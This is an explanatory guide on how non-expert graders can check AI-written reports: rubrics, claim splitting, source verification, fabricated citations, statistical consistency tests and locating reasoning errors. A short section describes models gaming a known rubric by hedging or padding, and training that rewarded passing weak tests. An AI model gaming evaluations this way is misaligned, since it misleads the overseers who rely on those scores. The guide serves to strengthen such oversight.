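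Reporting checklists in peer review are a weaker form of help. CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, lists what a report should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. In a randomised trial, Cobo and colleagues (2011) tested whether an additional review based on such checklists improved papers submitted to a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) summarises the result as a possible but inconclusive small improvement in quality.

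The trial measured the quality of the final manuscripts, so it does not show whether reviewers found more false claims. A reporting checklist is poorly suited to finding them, because a reviewer can confirm that a paper describes its randomisation without noticing that the method was biased. Conversely, Del Mar and Hoffmann warn that a missing item may only mean that the authors left out a detail.

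### Errors the author did not foresee

The answer about the bone contains a third error, which the expert who wrote the rubric did not think to ask about. The share of carbon-14 in the air *has* changed over time, so laboratories correct their dates against records such as tree rings. Because none of the five questions covers this, a grader could complete the table perfectly and still approve the claim.

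Experts anticipate different things when they write rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators separately wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. For one case, annotators using their own rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

A second author or a model can fill some gaps in a rubric. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, models wrote rubrics without seeing those of the software's maintainers and covered 91% of the maintainers' 242 criteria. When the maintainers later read the models' rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they had not thought of themselves.

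Model-written rubrics are not always this good. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods, which recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria the methods generated matched none of the experts'. *DoGBench* gave its models research on each task, along with writing principles that experts had reviewed, which may explain part of the difference. An expert should decide which generated criteria to keep.

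No rubric will cover every error, so the last item should be a search for anything the other items missed. To do this, the grader can list every specific claim that no question covered and pass the doubtful or important ones on for a source check. In the bone example, the list would include the sentence about carbon-14 in the air. A general impression is not enough, since unaided graders in the medical study found only about a fifth of the errors.

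If a rubric covers 70% of the errors in a set of answers and graders catch 90% of those, they find 63% of all errors. Adding an open question that catches a fifth of the errors outside the rubric raises the total to 69%. Expanding the rubric to cover 85% of the errors would then raise it to about 80%. It is therefore worth recording the errors that users or experts find later and turning them into new rubric questions. The supervisor should also apply the new questions to earlier answers, which may contain the same errors.

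### Work written to satisfy a known rubric

A rubric becomes less informative when the writer has seen it. A model given the questions about carbon-14 can include all five facts and still make false claims elsewhere. It can also hedge by writing that carbon-14 "decays into nitrogen or carbon-12". Training can have a similar effect even if the model is never shown the rubric, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests.

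Starace and colleagues therefore hid the rubric from the AI systems they tested, which had to infer from the paper what to reproduce. Teachers often keep part of their criteria private too. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) includes an assignment for which students saw a general rubric and the instructor graded with a fuller version. The writer then knows what the task requires but not every check.

A longer answer can also earn more marks because it has more chances to mention a required fact. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on 525 clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length. A rubric for non-experts can discourage padding by penalising errors it lists and failing any question that the work answers in two incompatible ways.

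If a model's developers receive detailed feedback on every answer, they will learn the rubric's hidden questions. A supervisor can leave some questions out of that feedback and compare scores on the two sets. If scores rise only on the questions the developers know about, the model has probably learned the rubric without becoming more accurate.

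## Choosing claims and checking them against sources

When no rubric covers a claim, a non-expert grader can still look it up. But a long report usually makes more claims than one person has time to check, so the grader has to work out what the text claims, choose the claims that most deserve checking, and find sources good enough to settle them.

### Splitting a passage into claims

The invented paragraph below is about James Lind, a naval surgeon who tested treatments for scurvy. Two of its claims are false.

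> In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, tested six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy. Only the two who received oranges and lemons improved, a remarkable result for its time. The Royal Navy ordered a general issue of lemon juice in 1759 (Lind, *A Treatise of the Scurvy*, 1753). The disease soon disappeared from its ships.

A grader can turn this into a list of claims in four steps. The steps roughly follow Claimify, a tool that uses a language model to split text into claims (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*).

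1. Remove anything that no source could settle. "A remarkable result for its time" is an opinion.
2. Work out what each word refers to. "Its ships" are the Royal Navy's. If readers would disagree about the meaning, mark the sentence as unclear instead of guessing.
3. Split the rest so that each claim can be true or false by itself.
4. Restore the context that each claim has lost, in square brackets, so that anyone can see what came from elsewhere in the text.

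The paragraph then contains seven claims:

1. James Lind was a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury* in 1747.
2. Lind tested six treatments for scurvy on twelve sailors in 1747.
3. Two of the sailors [in Lind's trial] received oranges and lemons.
4. The two sailors [who received oranges and lemons] improved.
5. None of the other ten sailors [in Lind's trial] improved.
6. The Royal Navy ordered a general issue of lemon juice in 1759.
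7. Scurvy soon disappeared from [the Royal Navy's] ships.

Claim 5 comes entirely from the word "only", and it is false. A grader who drops that word while splitting the text into claims will never check the claim. Claim 7 is too vague to check because "soon" could mean two years or twenty. The grader should ask for a date or a figure and not count the claim as correct until it has one.

It is also important not to correct anything at this stage. *FactReasoner* (2025), another automatic system, includes instructions for the model to copy false information exactly as it stands. Someone who corrects a strange date while splitting removes the error from the list but leaves it in the report.

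Missing context can lead a grader to the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling a man named Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the extracted claim is only "Miller has been described as an architect", a grader may find a building architect named John Miller and appear to confirm it. But adding every detail would make the list of claims unreadable. They suggest restoring context only where it could change the verdict. "The court" that halted the Florida recount needs no further description, because only one court fits.

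People need practice even to recognise which sentences contain a checkable claim. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from chatbot answers for Metropolitansky and Larson, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the last.

### FActScore and SAFE

Researchers developed this approach to measure how accurate language models are. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three models for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and others checked them against Wikipedia. The score of an answer y is

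f(y) = (1 ÷ |A<sub>y</sub>|) × Σ S(a, C)

where A<sub>y</sub> is the list of facts in the answer, C is the chosen source, and S(a, C) is 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 if it does not. This is simply the share of facts that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers.

The models, which are now very old, scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. A more lasting result is that whole sentences are often too large to judge as a unit. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others.

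The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia but less so for a medical report, where the name of a clinic would count as much as the dose of a drug. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers about animal health, therefore weights claims by risk.

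In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), SAFE splits an answer into atomic facts, searches for each and rates them individually. Metropolitansky and Larson reproduced its search procedure, in which a model writes a query, reads the results and refines the query, using up to five queries with three results each. A person could follow the same procedure, but reading up to 15 results per claim would be practical only for a few claims.

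### Errors made while splitting

If the list of claims misrepresents the text, even a perfect source check will test the wrong claims. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four automatic methods of extracting claims, using answers from Microsoft Copilot. The table shows how many of the extracted claims followed from the answers and how many of the answers' checkable details the claims covered.

| Method | Claims that followed from the text | Checkable details covered |
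|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore rarely distorted anything but left out almost half the details. DnD covered the most but distorted about one claim in nine. Metropolitansky and Larson were testing their own tool. A language model made most of these judgments, though the two researchers agreed with 97% of the coverage labels they checked by hand.

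Researchers who have since checked other systems by hand also found few serious distortions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one unfaithful claim among 410, and another 13 that were unclear without their context. *VetScore* reports faults in 11 of 120 passages, five of which involved a slight change of meaning. Correcting the faulty splits barely changed the scores. This is reassuring for measuring a model's average accuracy, but a grader looking for one dangerous error could still miss it if the split slightly changed the claim's meaning.

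*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of claims also affects the score. If a grader leaves out the vague claim about scurvy disappearing, four of the remaining six claims in the Lind paragraph are true, or 67%. Splitting claim 2 into separate claims about the year, the six treatments and the twelve sailors gives six true claims out of eight, or 75%. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. Two reports' scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both lists of claims.

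Splitting claims does not always make checking more accurate either. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that having automatic checkers judge smaller claims cost two to four times as much without consistently improving accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, and could make results worse when the checker received the same general evidence for every part. But a checker that leaves a complex claim whole may accept it after confirming only part of it, a recurring error in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

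These experiments used models as checkers, so they do not show how much splitting helps people. But it seems sensible for a grader to write the supporting passage beside each claim. If two claims would always have the same supporting passage, there is little reason to separate them.

### Which claims to check first

In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims in 155 words. At that density, a 3,000-word report would contain nearly 700 claims, far more than most graders have time to check. A grader can decide where to start by asking three questions.

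**What happens if the claim is wrong?** A doctor who reads about Lind to decide how to treat scurvy needs to know whether the fruit worked, but not the name of the ship, which makes no difference to the patient.

Specific details such as numbers, names, dates and quotations are easy to look up and easy to get wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. In a third of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted a word or number. For example, one biography called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week.

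Checking a claim that others depend on can reveal problems with several claims at once. If the Navy's order did not happen in 1759, the claim that scurvy "soon" disappeared is also in doubt, because "soon" is counted from that date.

A reader who checks only numbers and names would miss the false claim that no other sailors improved. Words such as "only", "all", "never" and "caused" are also worth checking, because they can turn a modest finding into a much stronger one.

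Min and colleagues found more errors in machine-written biographies of obscure people and in the later parts of each answer. ChatGPT's accuracy score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Newer models make fewer errors, but obscure subjects and the end of a long answer are still reasonable places to check more closely.

### What a small sample can miss

A grader might instead check a few claims at random and approve the report if they are all correct. Suppose a report has 40 claims, two of which are wrong, and the grader checks n of them. The first error escapes with probability (40 − n) ÷ 40. If it does, the second escapes with probability (39 − n) ÷ 39. The chance of missing both is therefore

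(40 − n)(39 − n) ÷ (40 × 39)

| Claims checked | Chance of missing both errors | Chance of meeting at least one | Chance of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 31 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Ten correct claims in a row are weak evidence that a report is free of errors. If two of a report's 40 claims are wrong, a grader who checks ten at random will find no errors more than half the time. The grader would have to check 31 claims, over three-quarters of the report, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

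The table assumes that the grader recognises every error they check. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of finding at least one error in 31 checks falls from 95% to 86%.

Choosing claims carefully can make a small number of checks more useful. Suppose the grader picks out the 20 riskiest claims and both errors are among them. Ten claims chosen at random from this group have a 76% chance of including at least one error, the same as 20 chosen at random from the whole report. If only one error is in the group, the chance is 50%, and if neither is, it is zero.

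The grader should also check a few randomly chosen claims that look safe. These checks should be recorded separately, because the error rate among the riskiest claims is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole report. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the grader should also check any claims that depend on it or cite the same source.

### Checking a source in order

Once a grader has chosen a claim, five questions take them from the reference to a verdict:

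1. **Does the source exist?** Search for the exact title in quotation marks, then look for the work itself in a library catalogue or on the publisher's site.
2. **Is it the source described?** Compare the title, authors, year and publisher, and open any link.
3. **Does it contain the claim?** Find the sentence, table or figure that supports it, and copy it out.
4. **Does it attach the same conditions?** Look for differences in the people studied, the dates, the units and the degree of certainty.
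5. **Do independent sources agree?** Find at least one that obtained the information separately.

The early questions take less time to answer, and if a reference fails one of them, the grader can skip the later questions about that source. The claim may still be true, so the grader then needs another source.

The paragraph about Lind cites his *Treatise of the Scurvy* for the Navy's order. The book exists and Lind wrote it, so the reference passes the first two questions. It fails the third, because a book from 1753 cannot report an order from 1759. A grader could notice this from the dates alone. Other histories give 1795 as the year of the order. The book does describe Lind's trial, but he reports that cider had the next best effect after the fruit, which contradicts the claim that nobody else improved.

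A working link does not answer the second question. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) describes a reference for an article on "few-shot learning" whose valid identifier led to a different article by different people. Another reference combined one article's real title with another article's real authors, so a grader who searched for either would find a genuine match.

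### How often nobody checks that a source exists

Fabricated references in published papers show how often people fail to check even whether a source exists. Authors, reviewers and editors could all have found these errors with a search.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. An automated system looked for references whose titles matched no existing publication. Among the 97.1 million references it could verify, it identified 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to HealthDay, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected.

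That is only one fabricated reference in about 24,000, so a reference picked at random from these papers will rarely be fabricated. The true number may be much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that papers in PubMed Central, the same biomedical archive, gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice the *Lancet* total for more than three years.

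The methods explain at least some of the difference. Topaz and colleagues counted references that their system could not find in any of several databases. Zhao and colleagues used a 10% sample of recent papers to measure how far the share of unmatched references had risen since before language models became common. Their estimate could include ordinary errors if those have also become more common, while a stricter search could miss some fabrications.

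Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 biology preprints, papers shared before peer review, to their final publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. This is better evidence of skipped checks than the totals because it follows the same references through review and editing.

Experts in artificial intelligence miss fabricated citations too. At least three reviewers assess each paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Shmatko and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 and list 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them (51 elsewhere on their page). They work for GPTZero, which sells a detector for such citations and benefits from finding many. But its staff confirmed each case, and anyone can check the published list.

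Their definition is also broader than the one in *The Lancet*. It includes a citation of a real paper that leaves out two authors, adds one and names the wrong conference. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of the same 100 citations as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified about 300 papers with fabricated references at language technology conferences, so the NeurIPS result doesn't depend on a company's count alone.

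A reader could have rejected many of these references without any expertise. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". The reviewers probably never read the reference lists closely, which is understandable because their main task is to judge the research.

A grader with hundreds of references can start with those that other models do not reproduce. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models. When at least three models agreed on a citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Real but obscure works will often fail this test, so disagreement is a reason to search for a reference, not to reject it.

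### Judging an unfamiliar source

A non-expert who finds a real source still has to decide whether to trust it. Professional fact checkers do this by lateral reading. After a quick look, they leave the site and open new browser tabs to find out what others say about it. Reading the site itself more carefully may not help, because an unreliable website can look professional and cite plenty of evidence.

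In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. Historians and students tended to read "vertically", staying on the page and studying its contents, and often trusted superficial features that a website's owner can easily manipulate. The fact checkers read less of each site but judged the sites better. When asked who had paid for a lawsuit in California, they quickly found credible information, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*.

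The fact checkers also practised "click restraint", which means looking through the search results before choosing one. Some historians and students did leave the page to search, but searched poorly. According to Stanford News (2017), they left out quotation marks when searching for an exact phrase, or clicked high-ranking links without considering why they ranked so high.

A grader can apply the method in a few minutes:

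1. Note who published the page, then leave it.
2. Search for the publisher's name, adding words such as "funding" or "criticism".
3. Read through the results and choose two or three from organisations with no connection to the publisher.
4. Return to the page only if it still seems reliable.

The study was small, and the fact checkers had years of practice, so reading a list of steps is unlikely to make other people as good as they were. It also tested judgments about websites, not about individual claims in scientific reports. But the historians were highly educated and used to judging documents, and they still misjudged websites. Knowing how to investigate a source seems to be a separate skill from knowing a subject, and a non-expert can learn it.

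### When a source check gives the wrong answer

**The source is real but does not support the claim.** Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than fabrication and harder to detect, although they did not count such cases. In biographies from PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues found citations in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones, so a citation was no sign of accuracy. The system is old, but graders still run the same risk of mistaking a source on the right topic for confirmation. If the grader cannot copy out a passage that supports the claim, the verdict should be "not found in the source", even if the source seems authoritative.

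**Several sources repeat one another.** Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit found 4,406 fabricated references. HealthDay, ThePrint and an announcement from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, give 4,046. Retraction Watch probably swapped two digits. If ten other sites copied its figure, a grader who counted pages would choose the wrong number. All these reports describe the same audit, so the three that agree confirm what the audit found but do not independently confirm that 4,046 references were fabricated.

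Two documents can also be more closely connected than they appear. Ansari found one of the fabricated NeurIPS citations in an earlier paper and suggests that a model learned it from there. But the earlier paper is probably a draft of the NeurIPS paper, since their titles are almost the same and both begin with the unusual name "NFL-BA". If so, the fabrication could have carried over from the draft without passing through a model's training data.

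A grader checking a reference should look for the work itself, not just a record of someone citing it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works listed on Google Scholar because other papers had cited them. Their method accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so it could miss a fabrication that had spread.

Searching for a claim in the report's own words can cause the same problem. The query "Royal Navy lemon juice 1759" favours pages that contain the wrong date, whereas "When did the Royal Navy start issuing lemon juice?" leaves the answer open. An AI-written summary above the search results needs checking as well. (The effect of showing graders retrieved passages is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

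**A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true.** In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this by rearranging true events from summaries of books and television programmes. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The rearranged version makes it seem that Mike was violent because Amy went out with John.

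Zheng and colleagues measured how well automatic methods distinguished the true versions from the rearranged ones, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. FActScore scored only 50.45 because it checks each fact separately and ignores their order. GPT-4o mini did best, with 64.23, when it compared the whole text with the source, though newer models may do better. A method that also checked the order of events scored more than eight points higher than the other claim-by-claim methods.

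Omissions can have a similar effect. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well for accuracy. It states that she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but omits how she regained her place and became queen.

A grader can reduce this risk by listing what the passage implies as well as what it states. Even with the date corrected to 1795, the paragraph about Lind suggests that his trial persuaded the Navy to issue lemon juice, although the order came 48 years after the trial. "Lind's trial led to the Navy's order" is therefore an eighth claim on the list and needs its own source.

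## Checking reasoning and calculations without subject knowledge

A grader can find some errors without consulting a source, because the wrong statement conflicts with something else in the work. These checks need only care and ordinary numeracy. In the invented passage below, a language model summarises a town's water accounts.

> The waterworks supplied 775 million litres last year. Meters recorded 620 million litres of use, so leaks took the other 155 million, or 25% of the supply. Homes accounted for 65% of use, businesses for 25% and public buildings for 20%. Each of the town's 12,000 residents therefore used about 920 litres a day at home. Streets with new pipes have half as many leaks as streets with old ones, so replacing the remaining old pipes would halve the losses and save about 115 million litres a year.

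| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare statements with each other | Half of 155 million is about 78 million, not 115 million | A mistake that the work repeats consistently |
| Redo totals and percentages | The shares of use add up to 110%, and 155 out of 775 is 20% | Wrong figures that add up |
| Check units and rough size | 920 litres is about six baths per person per day; the correct result is 92 | Errors too small to look odd |
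| Put the answer back into the problem | An answer that does not satisfy the original equation | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer, or the wrong equation |
| Try an extreme or simple case | If only one street still had old pipes, replacing them could hardly halve the losses | A rule that fails only in cases nobody tried |
| Run the code | A wrong result for an input with a known answer | Bugs that the chosen inputs do not trigger |
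| Ask whether the conclusion follows | Half as many leaks need not mean half as much lost water, since leaks differ in size | A valid argument from a false premise |

A conflict shows that there is an error, but often doesn't show where it is. One of the three shares of water use must be too high, and nothing in the passage indicates which. The figure for home use depends on the 65%, so the grader should flag that figure too. It sometimes helps to work out where a wrong number came from. Here, 155 is 25% of 620, so the model probably divided by the water used instead of the water supplied, and may have done the same elsewhere.

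Although these conflicts are simple to confirm, readers can easily miss them, especially if they are not looking for them, like many of those Cole and colleagues tested. It therefore seems sensible to check the numbers with a calculator in a separate pass before reading for the argument.

Running code also works better when the checker has a definite task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions with errors marked by experts, had programmers judge answers to competition programming problems. The programmers had to supply either four inputs that a program handled correctly or one on which it failed. Their detection rate was 98%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could also run programs, but they approved many wrong ones. The requirement to supply inputs is easy to copy, but it may not explain the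 difference, because the students had a ten-minute limit and may have been less skilled.

### Impossible averages

Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to find averages that cannot be right. Suppose a report gives a mean of 3.48 for 28 people who each answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 5. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so the reported mean is impossible.

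1. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be one too.
2. A mean that rounds to 3.48 is at least 3.475 and less than 3.485.
3. Multiplying both limits by 28 gives a total of at least 97.3 and less than 97.58.
4. No whole number lies in that range. A total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46, and 98 gives 3.50.

The mean is therefore impossible. For a mean M with D decimal places and N people, the total must lie in the range

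[(M − 0.5 × 10<sup>−D</sup>) × N, (M + 0.5 × 10<sup>−D</sup>) × N)

where the lower limit counts as part of the range and the upper limit does not.

The test works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so a wrong mean with a random ending would fail 72% of the time. With 80 people, it would fail 20% of the time, and with 100 or more, practically every mean passes.

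Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and found 71 with suitable data. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Researchers with more serious problems may have been less willing to share their data, so the nine are not a random sample.

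False alarms usually come from a wrong assumption about the data. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, 3.48 is possible, because 94 ÷ 27 is 3.481. It is also possible if each person's score is the average of two ratings, because the mean then comes from 56 numbers, and 195 ÷ 56 is 3.482. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, describes a dispute of this kind. A critic said that several means in a study of how men respond to smells were impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible.

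Ages cause a similar problem because researchers may record them in decimals. A missing final zero can also change the result. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 passes, but a mean of 3.40 fails.

Rounding can produce borderline cases. In a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group, one reported mean was 5.67. The nearest possible total, 227, gives a mean of exactly 5.675, which normally rounds to 5.68. The reported mean fails the test, but someone who cut off the last digit instead of rounding would get 5.67. The journal later retracted the article over concerns about its data and p-values. The commentary recommends stating the assumptions with the verdict, for example "impossible if all 28 people answered in whole numbers".

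### Inconsistent p-values

A free program called statcheck does a similar job for significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the amount of data) determine the p-value, and papers normally print all three. Statcheck finds them in the text, recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch.

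The program statcheck allows for rounding. If a paper reports "p < .05" for a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom, statcheck accepts the result. A t of exactly 2.0 would give a p-value of 0.055, but the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, for which p is 0.0498.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program statcheck on 30,717 articles. About half of those with readable tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that changed whether a result was significant. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found almost the same shares, 49% and 12%, in 6,268 linguistics articles. Of the individual p-values, 12.6% were inconsistent and 1.5% fell on the wrong side of 0.05. All these articles had appeared in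 journals, so editors and reviewers had missed errors that a program finds automatically.

Some of the flags are false alarms. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Of the 56 results that statcheck flagged, 11 had p reported as .000, which the human checkers had accepted although a p-value cannot be exactly zero. Another 11 were p-values that researchers had adjusted because they ran several tests. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) criticises statcheck for flagging such adjustments, which are often good practice. Statcheck can also pass a paper that leaves out a necessary adjustment.

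In *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), statcheck's developers later measured a detection rate of 85.3% to 100% and a false alarm rate of at most 4%, depending on the settings. They also found that adjustments were more common than they had first thought, but not common enough to explain the high rates of inconsistency. At the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate, nearly half the flags would be false alarms if 5% of the results were inconsistent.

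Those detection rates exclude results that statcheck cannot read. It read only 67.5% of the results in the 49 articles, mostly because it skips tables and any result with an extra number before the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried 187 ways of writing results and concluded that statcheck misses any that depart even slightly from one standard style. When statcheck flags nothing in a report, it may have been unable to read the results.

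Statcheck may still reduce errors when journals use it routinely. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two psychology journals that adopted it with two similar ones that did not, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell much faster in the journals that adopted it, but the journals were not chosen at random.

Both tests only show whether numbers are consistent with each other. If a language model invents a study with a mean of 3.46 and a matching p-value, the result will pass.

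### Finding the first step that does not follow

A chain of reasoning needs a check of each step, since one invalid step can undermine everything after it. A grader can work through a solution or argument as follows:

1. Number the steps, splitting any sentence that contains two.
2. Beside each step, write what it relies on: the question, an earlier step or an outside fact such as a formula.
3. Ask whether the earlier steps could be true and this one false. Redo any calculation, and try a general rule on a simple number.
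4. Stop at the first step that fails and write down why.
5. Look up the outside facts separately, as with any other claim.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, gives an example of an error that a non-expert with a calculator could catch. The problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts a full turn of 360° to get cos 208°. It then wrongly claims that cos θ always equals cos (180° − θ), and uses this to get 28.

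Substituting the answer back into the problem exposes the error, because cos 28° is 0.88 and cos 568° is −0.88. Testing the rule with θ = 0 shows where the error occurred, because the rule would make cos 0°, which is 1, equal to cos 180°, which is −1. A grader needs to know how to use a calculator's cosine button for these checks, but doesn't need to know any trigonometry.

Zheng and colleagues define errors as wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. They mark only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, if a solution finds that x is 2 instead of 3 and then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid but the result is wrong.

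Even annotators with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge struggled with this task. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. If no three agreed on the location of the first error, the researchers discarded the solution. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the rest are probably easier to judge than an ordinary set.

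A right final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those to school-level problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to the hardest set. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and current models may reason more soundly. But a grader who needs the argument as well as the answer, for example to reuse the method, still has to check the steps when the answer is right.

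### How well experts and models locate errors

*FindTheFlaws* tests separately whether people can recognise that a solution is flawed and whether they can identify the flaw. In one part, clinicians who could search online judged a model's long answers to difficult medical questions. Individual clinicians recognised 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the sound ones. In a separate score for flawed answers, their descriptions of the problem matched the reference description only 34% of the time.

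Some models had a similar gap. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at recognising flawed solutions but much worse at explaining what was wrong. Graders should therefore have to identify the faulty step and explain why it is wrong. A grader who rejects a flawed report because of a harmless oddity is right only by luck, and whoever corrects the report will fix the wrong thing.

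Flaws in an explanation are especially hard to identify when its conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues collected explanations that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. Even the programmers' descriptions of the faults matched the reference only 26% of the time, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what is wrong with such an explanation.

In 2024, the best model on *ProcessBench*, o1-mini, scored 87.9 out of 100 on a measure that balances accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. GPT-4o scored 61.9. Models have improved greatly since then, but so has the work they check. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked every step in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to open-ended maths problems, and judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely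 right. Errors tended to appear in the middle, so a grader who checks only the opening steps and the answer would miss many.

Finding the first error is also harder than judging steps one at a time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 76.7% of steps correctly on one set of questions and 73.8% on a more complex set, while its success at finding the first error fell from 70.0% to 53.2%.

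The newest results, on a different task, are no better. *CatchBench* (2026) asked models to name the decisive mistake in agents' failed runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. These benchmarks suggest that a model's claim about where an error lies needs checking. None of them tested people without subject knowledge, so they do not show how well a non-expert would do.

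Arithmetic flags are more dependable. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert read 189 steps that an automatic check had flagged for arithmetic errors and confirmed an error in 171 (90%). But an arithmetic check and a model judge together flagged no steps in 12% of the wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 35% of those from Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave only 20 wrong answers, so the 35% figure is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, errors in better models' work will be harder to find by checking steps.

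### Asking the same question again

Another check is to ask the system the same question several times and compare the answers. Invented details often change from one answer to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generates several more answers to the same prompt and flags sentences in the original answer that the new ones do not support.

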